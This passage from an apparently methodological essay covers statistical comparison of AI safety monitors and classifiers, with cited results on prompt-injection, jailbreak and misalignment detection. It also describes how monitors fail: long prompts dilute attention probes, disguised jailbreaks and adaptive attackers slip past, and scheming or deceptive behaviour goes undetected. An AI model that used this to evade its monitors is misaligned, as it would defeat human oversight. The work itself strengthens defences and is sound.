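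Other studies report a separate interval for each monitor, which makes poor use of paired data. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) adds two monitors in turn to an existing guardrail. One increases the share of attacks intercepted by 0.074, with an interval from 0.033 to 0.118, and the other by 0.100, with an interval from 0.041 to 0.161. The study calculates no interval for the difference of 0.026, so it rightly makes no claim of significance. However, the overlap between the two intervals doesn't show that the monitors are equally good. If the estimates are approximately normal, a correlation between them above about 0.93 would make the difference significant, and a correlation that high is possible when both monitors are tested on the same attacks.

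Bajwa and Poesio also report a bootstrap interval for each probe's AUROC. On deception data like the training data, three of their five probes had an AUROC of 1.000, so this test set could not rank those three.

*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026), a study of face recognition, uses McNemar's test to compare decisions and DeLong's test to compare AUROCs, because two systems can tie at one threshold and still differ over the whole range. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Monitor developers could use the same combination, with grouped versions of both tests if their cases are not independent.

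None of these studies uses the Vuong test. One likely reason is that the test needs probabilities, while many monitor studies report verdicts or AUROCs. For frozen monitors with probability scores and independent cases, the Diebold–Mariano test with log loss is the same calculation, so a developer can use it instead.

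## Better average fit and better alarm decisions

Comparing two frozen monitors by log loss shows which one gives better probabilities on average. But whether a monitor raises an alarm depends only on which side of the threshold its score falls. One monitor can therefore have a clearly lower log loss than the other without making any better alarm decisions, and it can even miss more unsafe outputs.

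### Same alarms, different loss

Suppose a monitor C gives every output a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9 of being unsafe. C is calibrated, meaning that in the long run 10% of the outputs it gives 0.1 are unsafe, as are 90% of those it gives 0.9. Monitor D gives 0.4 wherever C gives 0.1, and 0.6 wherever C gives 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, C and D raise the same alarms. They also have the same AUROC, because they rank the outputs in the same order.

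Both monitors lean the right way on 90% of outputs. On these, C's log loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and D's is −ln 0.6 = 0.511, so D's is 0.405 higher. On the other 10%, C's loss is 2.303 and D's is 0.916, so D's is 1.386 lower. The mean difference is

0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.226,

with a standard deviation of 0.54. On 100 outputs the expected z is 0.226 × √100 / 0.54, or about 4.2, so the test would almost always favour C. This verdict is correct, since C is closer to the truth, but at a threshold of 0.5 an operator would gain nothing by switching from D to C.

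D's badly scaled scores are easy to fix. Multiplying its log-odds by 5.4 turns a score of 0.4 into 0.1 and 0.6 into 0.9, and a developer could estimate that factor from a separate set of labelled outputs. Recalibrating both monitors before comparing their log losses makes sense, because otherwise a significant result may reflect only bad scaling.

Suppose that at threshold t a miss costs 1 − t and a false alarm costs t, the relative costs that make t the best threshold for a calibrated monitor. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that log loss is the total of these costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted by 1/(t(1 − t)). C and D incur the same costs at every threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. The whole difference of 0.226 comes from thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4, where D raises an alarm on every output, and between 0.6 and 0.9, where D never raises one.

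So calibration matters to an operator who sets the threshold by weighing misses against false alarms. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 4, the best threshold for calibrated probabilities is 0.2. Suppose 100 outputs fall in the low-scoring group and 10 of them are unsafe. C raises no alarms and misses all 10, for a loss of 40. D's probability of 0.4 is above the threshold, so it raises 90 false alarms, for a loss of 90. But if the operator sets each threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate on past data, the scale of the scores has no effect.

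### Lower loss, more misses

The earlier comparison of the invented monitors A and B favoured A, with a z of 2.53, but did not establish their miss rates. Now suppose the developer sets each monitor's threshold so that it raises 9 false alarms on the 900 safe outputs, a rate of 1%. Of the 100 unsafe outputs, A catches 80 and B catches 86. They catch 76 in common, A alone catches 4, B alone catches 10, and both miss 10.

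B has fewer misses than A and no more false alarms, but A has the lower log loss. A's advantage comes from the safe outputs, which far outnumber the unsafe ones. If A gives a typical safe output a 0.05 probability of being unsafe and B gives it 0.09, A's loss on that output is about 0.04 lower, but neither monitor is close to raising an alarm.

McNemar's test compares the monitors' alarms directly. For the unsafe outputs, it tests whether the two detection rates are equal, using only the 14 outputs on which the monitors disagree. If the rates were equal, a split at least as uneven as the observed 10 to 4 would occur 18% of the time. The observed misses therefore favour B, but not strongly enough to rule out chance. The difference in detection rates is 6 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −1 to 13.

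The 18% comes from the exact, coin-toss version of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that this version is too cautious. They calculated the false-positive rates of several versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At the 5% level, the exact test's average rate was 2.0%. The rate for the normal approximation without a continuity correction exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in these scenarios, and it had nearly as much power as the normal approximation.

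For A and B the mid-p value is 0.12, so the conclusion stays the same. In the earlier example of two monitor versions that split 20 disagreements 15 to 5, the mid-p value is 0.027, much closer to the normal approximation's 0.025 than to the exact test's 0.041. The approximation was therefore better there than the small number of disagreements might suggest.

As with the sign test, a developer should run McNemar's test separately on unsafe and safe outputs, because a pooled test counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Medical researchers often test the two kinds of error separately. For example, *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares software with an emergency physician at reading chest X-rays. It tests detection on patients with a finding and false alarms on patients without one, and applies Holm's correction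 across eight kinds of finding.

Splitting the data leaves only 100 of the developer's 1,000 labelled outputs for comparing detection rates. If the true rates at which each monitor catches unsafe outputs that the other misses were 4% and 10%, as observed, a test would need about 300 unsafe outputs to have 80% power. *Compbdt*, which describes a program for comparing two medical tests on the same patients, also reports from simulations that the base rate and sample size strongly affect the error rates and power of such comparisons.

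### Detection at the same false-alarm rate

McNemar's test takes both thresholds as given. That suits an operator choosing between two finished systems, but a developer may want to know which monitor would detect more at the same true false-alarm rate. Nine false alarms in 900 safe outputs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.9%, so A and B may have different true rates.

Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate can matter as much as the choice of unsafe outputs. Suppose two monitors are equally good, and each detects 4 percentage points more unsafe outputs when its false-alarm rate rises from 0.8% to 1.3%. If one has a true false-alarm rate of 0.8% and the other 1.3%, the second will seem 4 points better at detection, even if each raised 9 false alarms in the sample.

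A bootstrap can take the thresholds into account. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, describe a software package with such a test:

1. Draw new samples of safe and unsafe cases at random from the originals, with replacement, keeping the numbers in each class the same and using the same cases for both monitors.
2. In the new sample, find each monitor's detection rate at the chosen false-alarm rate. This means finding each threshold again.
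3. Record the difference between the two detection rates.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, and divide the original difference by the standard deviation of the 2,000 differences to get z.

If this standard deviation were 5 percentage points for A and B, the 6-point difference would give a z of 1.2, compared with 1.6 when the thresholds are fixed. If the developer chose the thresholds on a separate calibration set, the bootstrap should resample that set as well.

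The bootstrap works badly for thresholds set by the most extreme scores. With 900 safe outputs, a threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate depends on the one or two highest safe scores, and no resample can contain a score higher than the original maximum. An operator who needs such a low rate needs many more safe outputs.

An example from Robin and colleagues, using data on 141 patients with brain haemorrhages, shows the difference between fixing a threshold and fixing a false-alarm rate. At one threshold of a clinical score, the 95% interval was 26% to 54% for the detection rate and 1.1% to 11% for the false-alarm rate. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 10%, the interval for the detection rate was 33% to 69%. They point out that it would be wrong to report the first detection interval without the false-alarm interval.

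They also compared this clinical score with a blood marker over parts of the curve that relates detection to false alarms. Where false alarms were below 10%, the two did not differ significantly (p = 0.8). Where detection was above 90%, the clinical score was significantly better (p = 0.005), but that result doesn't help a doctor who needs few false alarms.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested language models as safety classifiers with and without written reasoning before the verdict. At the default threshold of 0.5, reasoning raised the average accuracy of a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters from 76.9% to 80.6%. The reasoning version raised false alarms on 15.3% of safe texts at that threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, the model detected only 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without it.

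Reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 and 1, including on cases the model got wrong. In one example, a user asked for a video script about making money with AI tools. The model initially gave this harmless request a 9% probability of being unsafe, but raised it to 99% after reasoning. To keep false alarms at 1%, the threshold must be higher than the scores of nearly all such confident mistakes, so the monitor also misses many unsafe texts.

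The same study found that when models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell to zero on several datasets. So many texts in those datasets shared the same few coarse scores that every threshold produced either too many false alarms or no alarms at all. For one model without reasoning, average detection was 30.6% with scores based on the probabilities of the answer words and 10.0% with stated confidence. The two kinds of score ranked most texts similarly, so a measure of overall ranking would have hidden much of this difference.

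### DeLong's test for the AUROC

DeLong's test compares the overall ranking ability of two monitors. For each unsafe case, one calculates the share of safe cases that score lower, counting ties as half. The average of these shares is the AUROC. For each safe case, one similarly calculates the share of unsafe cases that score higher. Subtracting monitor B's shares from monitor A's gives one difference per case, and the standard error of the AUROC difference is approximately

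√(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀),

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of these differences among the n₁ unsafe and n₀ safe cases. The AUROC difference divided by this standard error is z.

Suppose two monitors have AUROCs of 0.955 and 0.935 on 100 unsafe and 900 safe outputs, with s₁ = 0.10 and s₀ = 0.09. The standard error is 0.0104 and z is 1.92, just short of significance. With the other figures unchanged, doubling the number of safe outputs would raise z only to 1.96, while doubling the number of unsafe outputs would raise it to 2.6. The number of unsafe outputs is the main limit on the test's power, as it is for McNemar's test on detection rates.

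Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) write in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* that the test is designed for two fixed models and a common test set independent of their training data. When they simulated 20,000 comparisons of equally good models, with 50 cases in each class, the test rejected equality about 5% of the time, as it should. The failures with nested models described earlier arise when researchers reuse the training data to test the models.

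Cross-validated scores can also invalidate the test, since they come from several models trained on overlapping data. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) built pairs of models with equal expected performance and compared them by ten-fold cross-validation. On a forest cover dataset, DeLong's test found a significant difference 21% of the time, which rose to 77% when they repeated the cross-validation 30 times.

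Even a valid DeLong result doesn't determine which monitor detects more unsafe outputs at a low false-alarm rate. If every unsafe output scored higher than exactly 92% of safe outputs, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that only 5% of safe outputs exceeded would detect none of the unsafe ones.

### Gao's audit of activation monitors

In 2026, Gao published an audit of how well activation monitors with good AUROCs work as alarms. It covers four settings:

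- "High-stakes" user inputs, from the data of McKenzie and colleagues.
- Requests that a small Llama model will go on to refuse, which the monitor must predict before the model writes anything.
- AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads a tool's output containing planted instructions. The monitor predicts whether the agent will carry them out.
- ST-WebAgentBench, in which an agent works in a web browser and the monitor predicts whether it will fail the task.

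Each setting has a monitor based on the text, one based on activations and one that combines both. The text monitor for high-stakes inputs uses only the words. The text monitors in the other settings also use forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model.

Gao set each threshold on separate safe calibration cases, requiring 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would be below 5% or below 10%. The last two pairs of columns below show the results on the test data.

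| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | False alarms (5% limit) | Detection (5% limit) | False alarms (10% limit) | Detection (10% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| High-stakes inputs | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| High-stakes inputs | Both | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
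| Refusals | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| Refusals | Both | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo | Activations | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo | Both | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |

On high-stakes inputs, the combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64.2% of cases under the 5% false-alarm limit. The small calibration set explains part of this shortfall. With 69 safe cases, the highest safe score was the only threshold that met the confidence requirement, and it produced just 0.7% false alarms on the test data. The 64.2% is therefore closer to a detection rate at 1% false alarms than at 5%. More calibration cases would probably have allowed a lower threshold.

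A small difference in AUROC can also hide a large difference in detection. Adding activations to the text monitor for high-stakes inputs raised the AUROC by less than 0.02 but detection under the 5% limit by 26.5 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43). For refusals the gain was 10.6 points (interval 7.5 to 13.9). Gao therefore concludes that a good AUROC is not enough to establish a working alarm, but does not conclude that activation monitors fail.

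The starkest result is on AgentDojo, where another monitor, which averages activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922. Under the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions, and under the 10% limit it caught four. Catching none of 38 is still compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The AUROC is also computed over individual attempts, while the detection rate counts cases, each of which includes up to ten attempts by the agent.

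The choice of unit has a large effect on false alarms. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each row of a dataset, and a safe task contains ten independent rows, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%.

If each row has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, a task with twenty independent rows has a 64.2% chance of at least one. Rows from the same task are rarely independent, and dependence can raise or lower the rate per task, so the rate per row alone doesn't determine it. In a task with ten rows, the rate per task would be 5% if all the rows always triggered alarms together and 50% if no two ever did. If the ten rows were independent, keeping the rate per task at 5% would require a rate of about 0.5% per row.

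For this reason, Gao set the AgentDojo thresholds using the highest score among the safe attempts in each case. This choice suits a system that retries tasks, and detection depended heavily on it. Under the 5% limit, the text monitor detected 2 of 38 unsafe cases with ten attempts per case, and 5 of 14 with one attempt.

Under the 10% false-alarm limit, the three main AgentDojo monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of safe cases. The activation monitor raised 14 in 75 cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a result at least that bad would have had a probability of about 0.17%, so the cause was probably a shift between the two sets. A low overall rate can also hide a high rate on some tasks. Under the 5% limit, the text monitor's overall false-alarm rate was 2.7%, but both false alarms involved tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the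 rate was 14.3%.

Gao's procedure found no working threshold on ST-WebAgentBench, so it raised no alarms. The activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent safe cases for calibration. Certifying a 10% limit on false alarms takes at least 29 such cases, and a 5% limit takes at least 59. Gao does not count the absence of false alarms as a success.

In one experiment, a monitor's alarm decisions improved while its AUROC fell. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to rank well only where false alarms were below 10%. This lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but raised detection under the 10% limit from 77.8% to 81.1% and cut false alarms from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result is a counterexample to choosing monitors by AUROC, but weak evidence for this training method, because Gao had already seen the test results. A separate version trained for the 5% limit lowered detection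 from 71.9% to 57.4%.

No monitor met all of the audit's requirements for a valid alarm, which included at least 80% detection under both limits. Gao describes the 80% threshold as a rule for this project, not a universal standard. The samples were small. AgentDojo had 38 unsafe cases, two fewer than the planned minimum, and covered one type of attack and four groups of tasks. Both agent settings used a single 7-billion-parameter model and activations from a single layer. Gao had also seen earlier results on the other two datasets before analysing them. The four settings weren't chosen at random, so they can't be used to estimate how often activation monitors fail in practice.

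### The case for AUROC and log loss

The main advantage of the AUROC and log loss is that they use much more of the data. In the comparison of A and B, McNemar's test on detection used 14 outputs, while the test on log loss used all 1,000. The AUROC compares every unsafe output with every safe one, for 90,000 pairs in total. When unsafe cases are scarce, a comparison at a 1% false-alarm rate may be too noisy to detect even a large improvement. A developer who is still choosing among probe designs may therefore do better with a measure that is less relevant but more precise.

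Neither measure requires a threshold. Bajwa and Poesio compare probes by AUROC because, following McKenzie and colleagues, they think ranking is what matters in monitoring. They add that no single threshold is comparable across their two types of probe, only one of which has scores centred on zero, or between data that resemble the training data and data that don't. Setting each probe's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate makes the probes comparable on one kind of data, but a threshold that gives 1% false alarms there may give 10% on another kind.

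An operator may also not have chosen a false-alarm rate yet, or may change it when reviewers become busier. A monitor with a higher detection rate at every false-alarm rate is then the safer choice, but a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee this because the two ROC curves may cross. Log loss is useful when another calculation uses the probabilities, such as averaging two monitors' scores or weighing an action's expected harm against its benefit. Monitor D's underconfident probabilities would distort both calculations.

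When the permitted range of false-alarm rates is known only roughly, a partial AUROC over that range, like the one Cunningham and colleagues used, is a reasonable compromise. DeLong's standard formula doesn't cover partial AUROC, so Robin and colleagues test it with a bootstrap.

### Better than a rival and good enough

All these tests only compare classifiers with each other. Even if a test had shown that A detects more than B, A might still miss too much to be useful. The developer needs a separate estimate of A's miss rate, and paired data don't make that estimate more precise.

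Monitor A missed 20 of 100 unsafe outputs. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 13% to 29%. If the operator can tolerate a miss rate of 15%, these data aren't enough to tell whether A is acceptable. With very few unsafe cases, the interval is so wide that it is almost useless. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* (2026) describes a model that detects 11 of 12 malignant tumours. Its detection rate is 91.7%, with a 95% interval from 61.5% to 99.8%.

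False-alarm rates are often much lower than miss rates, so certifying them takes more cases. Suppose a monitor with a fixed threshold raises no alarm on n independent safe outputs. If its true false-alarm rate were q, the probability of this would be (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below q, the developer needs this probability to be at most 0.05, and therefore

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

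| False-alarm rate to rule out | Safe cases needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same sample sizes apply when the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among the n safe cases, as in Gao's audit. For a fixed threshold, they are minimums because they assume no false alarms, and a good monitor can easily raise one. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% has only about a 22% chance of raising no alarm on 299 safe outputs. If one false alarm is allowed, ruling out a 5% rate takes 93 safe outputs instead of 59.

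The cases also have to be independent and come from the traffic on which the monitor will run. Outputs in ordinary traffic are nearly always safe and need little labelling, so a developer can usually collect 2,995 safe ones. But 2,995 messages from 50 users are not fully independent, so they provide less assurance than the formula suggests. A comparable guarantee for the miss rate is much harder to get, because ruling out a miss rate of 1% would take 299 independent unsafe cases with no misses, and few developers have that many realistic ones.

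### When no difference is found

A non-significant result doesn't show that two monitors are equivalent, because the sample may just have been too small to detect a difference. An operator who chose the cheaper of A and B because the p-value was 0.18 might accept many more misses.

To show that two monitors are practically equivalent, the developer first has to state a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and the developer has to reject this in both directions. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

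A and B fail this test with a margin of 5 percentage points. The 90% interval for B's detection rate minus A's runs from about −0.1 to 12.1 points, so the data establish neither a difference nor equivalence. The one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test, checks only whether one monitor is worse than the other by more than the margin. B passes and A fails, because the interval excludes a 5-point disadvantage for B but not for A.

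B's false-alarm rate must also pass, since a monitor can always detect more by raising more alarms. If 3 of each monitor's 9 false alarms were on outputs where the other raised none, the 90% interval for the difference in false-alarm rates would be about ±0.45 percentage points, which is within a margin of 0.5. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* describes the same two-part problem in medicine. In one of its examples, two scans for recurrent cancer each detected 73% of cases, but one raised false alarms on 12% of patients without cancer and the other on 4%.

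Showing that two monitors are equivalent usually takes more data than a developer expects. If two monitors had the same detection rate and, like A and B, disagreed on 14% of unsafe outputs, showing equivalence within 5 points with 80% power would take about 480 unsafe outputs. Showing it within 2 points would take about 3,000.

A difference can also be statistically significant and too small to matter. The 90% interval for the difference in log loss between A and B runs from 0.007 to 0.033, which excludes zero. With a margin of 0.05, the whole interval would lie within the margin, so the monitors would be both significantly different and practically equivalent. Such a margin is difficult to choose because a given difference in log loss doesn't correspond to a particular number of misses. A margin for detection rates is easier to defend. If an operator expects 200 unsafe outputs a year, a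 detection rate 5 percentage points lower means 10 more misses.

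## Why a result may not hold on a new distribution

The z of 2.53 for the invented monitors A and B applies to the evaluation distribution, which supplied the 1,000 labelled outputs. An operator wants to know which monitor will do better on future traffic, which may come from a different distribution. Using the result to answer that question requires assuming that the difference between the monitors carries over to the new traffic, and the test provides no evidence for that assumption.

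### From one distribution to another

The argument for choosing A has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A has a lower expected loss than B on the evaluation distribution.
2. The new distribution resembles the evaluation distribution closely enough that the same monitor is better on both.
3. Therefore, A has a lower expected loss than B on the new distribution.

The argument is valid, and the test supports its first premise. But the argument also assumes that the new distribution is similar to the evaluation distribution, and the test can't show whether that is true because all 1,000 outputs came from the evaluation distribution.

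A larger evaluation sample would barely help. With a million outputs and the same mean and standard deviation, the 95% interval for the loss difference would narrow from 0.005–0.035 to 0.0195–0.0205, but it would still apply only to the evaluation distribution. The difference on the new distribution equals the old difference plus the change caused by the shift. Suppose the developer judges from past deployments that such changes have a standard deviation of 0.05 and are as likely to help A as B. The total uncertainty is then √(0.0079² + 0.05²) = 0.0506 with 1,000 outputs and 0.0500 with a million, a reduction of about 1%. If the changes are roughly normal, the probability that A is better on the new distribution is about 65% in both cases.

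Under log loss, the premise that the new distribution is similar to the tested one always needs justification. If two monitors give an input different probabilities of being unsafe, the monitor with the higher probability has the lower loss if the input is unsafe and the higher loss if it is safe. Each monitor is therefore better on some possible distribution. One monitor can be better on every input only if something, such as a written policy, fixes each input's label. Even then, no sample can establish that one monitor is better on every input.

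The premise requires only that the ranking of the monitors stays the same. A could still be better even if both monitors miss far more unsafe outputs than before. Knowledge of how the monitors work, or results from other distributions, can make the premise plausible.

### A changed base rate

On average, A's log loss is 0.04 lower than B's on safe outputs and 0.16 higher on unsafe ones. If the share of unsafe outputs is p and the outputs within each class stay the same, the mean loss difference is

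0.04(1 − p) − 0.16p = 0.04 − 0.20p.

This is +0.02 at the original base rate of 10%, zero at 20% and negative above that. On a test set that is half unsafe, it is −0.06. If the differences vary as much within each class as they did in the original sample, a test on 1,000 such outputs would give a z of about −7.2, strongly favouring B. The only change is the proportion of unsafe outputs the developer collected; the monitors and the kinds of output are the same.

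Balanced test sets like this are common. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, tested sycophancy probes on new data using 500 sycophantic replies and 500 candid ones. In ordinary traffic, where unsafe outputs are rare, the expected difference between A and B would be close to +0.04. A developer could therefore find B significantly better on a balanced test set and deploy it on traffic where A has the lower log loss. Deploying B might still be the right choice, because when one output in 10,000 is unsafe, the average log loss hardly depends on the unsafe outputs.

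Part of the reversal may come from outdated probabilities. A monitor calibrated when 10% of outputs were unsafe gives probabilities that are too low when half are unsafe. Correcting them means multiplying the odds by 9, because the odds that an output is unsafe have risen from 1:9 to 1:1. Suppose A gives a safe output a 0.05 probability of being unsafe and B gives it 0.09. The correction raises these to 0.32 and 0.47, and A's advantage in log loss on that output grows from 0.04 to 0.25. If A and B give an unsafe output probabilities of 0.60 and 0.70, the correction raises these to 0.93 and 0.95, and B's advantage shrinks from 0.15 to 0.02.

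After recalibration, A might therefore stay ahead even on a half-unsafe test set. To find out, the developer has to recalculate the losses from the individual scores rather than from the class averages of +0.04 and −0.16, because the correction affects each output differently. Neither the base rate nor the correction affects the AUROC or the detection rate at a given false-alarm rate, as long as the uncorrected outputs within each class stay the same.

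### A changed mix of inputs

The shares of other categories can change too. In an earlier example, 600 of the 1,000 outputs were short and 400 were long, with mean loss differences of +0.06 and −0.04. If the share of short outputs is s, the overall difference is

0.06s − 0.04(1 − s) = 0.10s − 0.04.

The result reverses when fewer than 40% of outputs are short. An operator who started using the same model to write long reports could easily lower the share below 40%. The sample contains both short and long outputs, so the developer can foresee this reversal, but only by looking at the two kinds separately.

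A new mix can also change the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, as a shift probably did with Gao's AgentDojo monitors.

### A changed meaning of "unsafe"

Sometimes the inputs stay the same and the labels change. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, point out that companies often need to enforce their own rules, such as protecting particular intellectual property, and that broad misuse datasets don't match these rules. They warn that a detector trained on a hate-speech dataset will also flag harmless discussions of ethnic cultures.

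In the earlier example of labelling errors, A was right on 65 of the 100 outputs on which the monitors disagreed, for a z of 3.0. Suppose that both monitors are then deployed at a security company, which permits some technical content that the original policy prohibited. In 20 of the 65 cases, A had raised an alarm on content that is now allowed. A is therefore right on only 45 of the outputs and B on 55, for a z of −1.0. The texts are identical and only the correct labels have changed, so the developer could not have discovered this reversal by checking whether the new texts resembled the old ones.

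### Inputs of a kind never sampled

Two monitors can agree on every test case and still differ widely on other inputs. Suppose two logistic probes each reduce an output to a single list of 4,096 activations. The lists from 1,000 test outputs span at most 1,000 dimensions. In the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 3,096, the probes' weights can differ by any amount without changing any test score. If the probes differ only in those dimensions, a paired test will find no difference between them.

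A new input may have activations in the dimensions where the two probes' weights differ. Suppose the input is unsafe and one probe gives that a probability of 0.9, while the other's log-odds are lower by 10. The second probe then gives it a probability of about 0.0004, so its log loss is 7.8 instead of 0.1. If the weights differed twice as much, so would the log-odds, and the gap between the losses has no upper limit.

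Even rare inputs of this kind can change the result. Suppose they make up 1% of new traffic and are missing from the sample. If A's mean loss is 2 higher than B's on these inputs and 0.02 lower on the rest, A's overall advantage is 0.99 × 0.02 − 0.01 × 2 ≈ 0. A gap of 2 requires only that, on a typical input of the new kind, A assign the true label about a seventh of the probability that B does.

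### Long and disguised prompts

Kramár and colleagues measured how well monitors for cyberattack requests perform on inputs they weren't trained on. The training set had 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The team left out long prompts because training on them cost 22 times as much. They then set each probe's threshold using short prompts and tested the probes on nine sets, including long prompts, some nearly a million tokens long.

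The table gives miss rates on the five sets of attacks and false-alarm rates on ordinary long prompts.

| Monitor | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Automated red teaming | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 0.5% |
| Plain attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 0.0% |
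| Sliding-window probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 1.23% |
| Early AlphaEvolve probe | 9.28% | 7.79% | 33.20% | 42.28% | 28.07% | 1.11% |
| Highest-token probe | 8.35% | 0.0% | 2.70% | 0.8% | 3.94% | 43.97% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.7% |

On short attacks, the plain attention probe missed 9.98% and the sliding-window probe missed 8.58%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On long attacks, the plain probe missed 87.88% and the sliding-window probe missed 3.03%. The study gives conflicting sizes for the long-attack set, but a gap of 85 percentage points couldn't be due to chance at any of those sizes.

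The designs explain the gap. Suppose a prompt contains 20 harmful tokens, and the attention probe gives each of them 100 times the weight of an ordinary token. The harmful tokens get 92% of the weight in a prompt of 200 tokens, but only 0.2% in a prompt of 900,000. The sliding-window probe averages only ten tokens at a time, so more text can't dilute the harmful passage. More text does give the probe more chances to raise a false alarm, which fits its higher false-alarm rate on long prompts. No test on short prompts, however large, could have revealed this result, though someone who understood the designs could have predicted its direction.

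The plain attention probe did slightly better when the training and test data came from the same distribution. The team also tested its designs on public datasets of this kind, with tasks such as judging ethical statements and classifying news. The plain attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for the sliding-window design. These tests used a different language model, but a developer who relied on them would have had a weak reason to prefer the plain attention probe, even though it missed seven in eight long attacks.

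The early AlphaEvolve probe did about as well as the sliding-window probe on short attacks, but it missed 42.28% of the known jailbreaks, while the sliding-window probe missed 2.41%. On prompts from an automated red-teaming system, the early AlphaEvolve probe did better, missing 28.07% while the sliding-window probe missed 42.46%. Both sets contain disguised attacks, so a monitor's success on one kind of disguise is weak evidence of how it will handle another.

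None of the 16 classifiers was best on every set. The highest-token probe, an attention probe that switches to the highest token scores after training, came closest to being best on attacks, but it raised false alarms on 44% of ordinary long prompts because the threshold the team set on short prompts was far too low for long ones. Since the false-alarm rates in the table differ so much, the miss rates don't show which probe would detect the most at the same false-alarm rate.

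The team's significance results use a weighted average over all nine sets, so they also depend on the weights. An operator who expected mostly attacks like those from the red-teaming system would give the red-teaming set more weight and might prefer the early AlphaEvolve probe.

### Inputs chosen in response to the monitor

People trying to get past a monitor change their inputs according to what has worked, so the distribution of inputs depends on which monitor the operator deploys and keeps changing as attackers learn. The operator needs to compare monitor A's miss rate on the inputs attackers would send if A were deployed with monitor B's miss rate on the inputs they would send if B were deployed. A paired test can't make this comparison because it runs both monitors on the same cases.

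The number of misses in a fixed sample may not matter much to such an attacker. In the earlier sample, A missed 20 of the 100 unsafe outputs and B missed 14. If A's 20 have nothing obvious in common and B's 14 all share one recognisable feature, B may be easier to exploit.

Collections of past attacks can also be misleading. If a developer builds a test set from attacks that got past B, B's miss rate on it is 100% by construction. A will probably look much better, even if it would do no better than B once attackers had adapted to it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite research in which attackers who knew the defence could bypass most existing safeguards. Testing on known attacks is still useful, because many attackers reuse public methods.

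### New kinds of failure

The monitored model may also start to misbehave in ways that the monitor's training data didn't include. This is hard to test with commercial text classifiers because outsiders don't know what they were trained on. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided the problem by training their own classifiers on about 85,000 conversations and withholding seven kinds of failure for testing. The withheld failures in their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), are jailbreaks, scheming, extreme sycophancy, attempts to control the user, insecure code and two forms of deception about the use of software tools. The underlying language models' pretraining data probably included similar text, but the classifiers were never trained on such text labelled as unsafe.

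The team set each threshold to give 1% false alarms on safe conversations like those in the training data. A classifier built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, then detected 90.8% of familiar failures. On the new kinds, its detection rate ranged from 82.7% for attempts to control the user to 0.0% for insecure code, with an average of 31.3%. (The published average of 38.8% also includes the familiar failures.)

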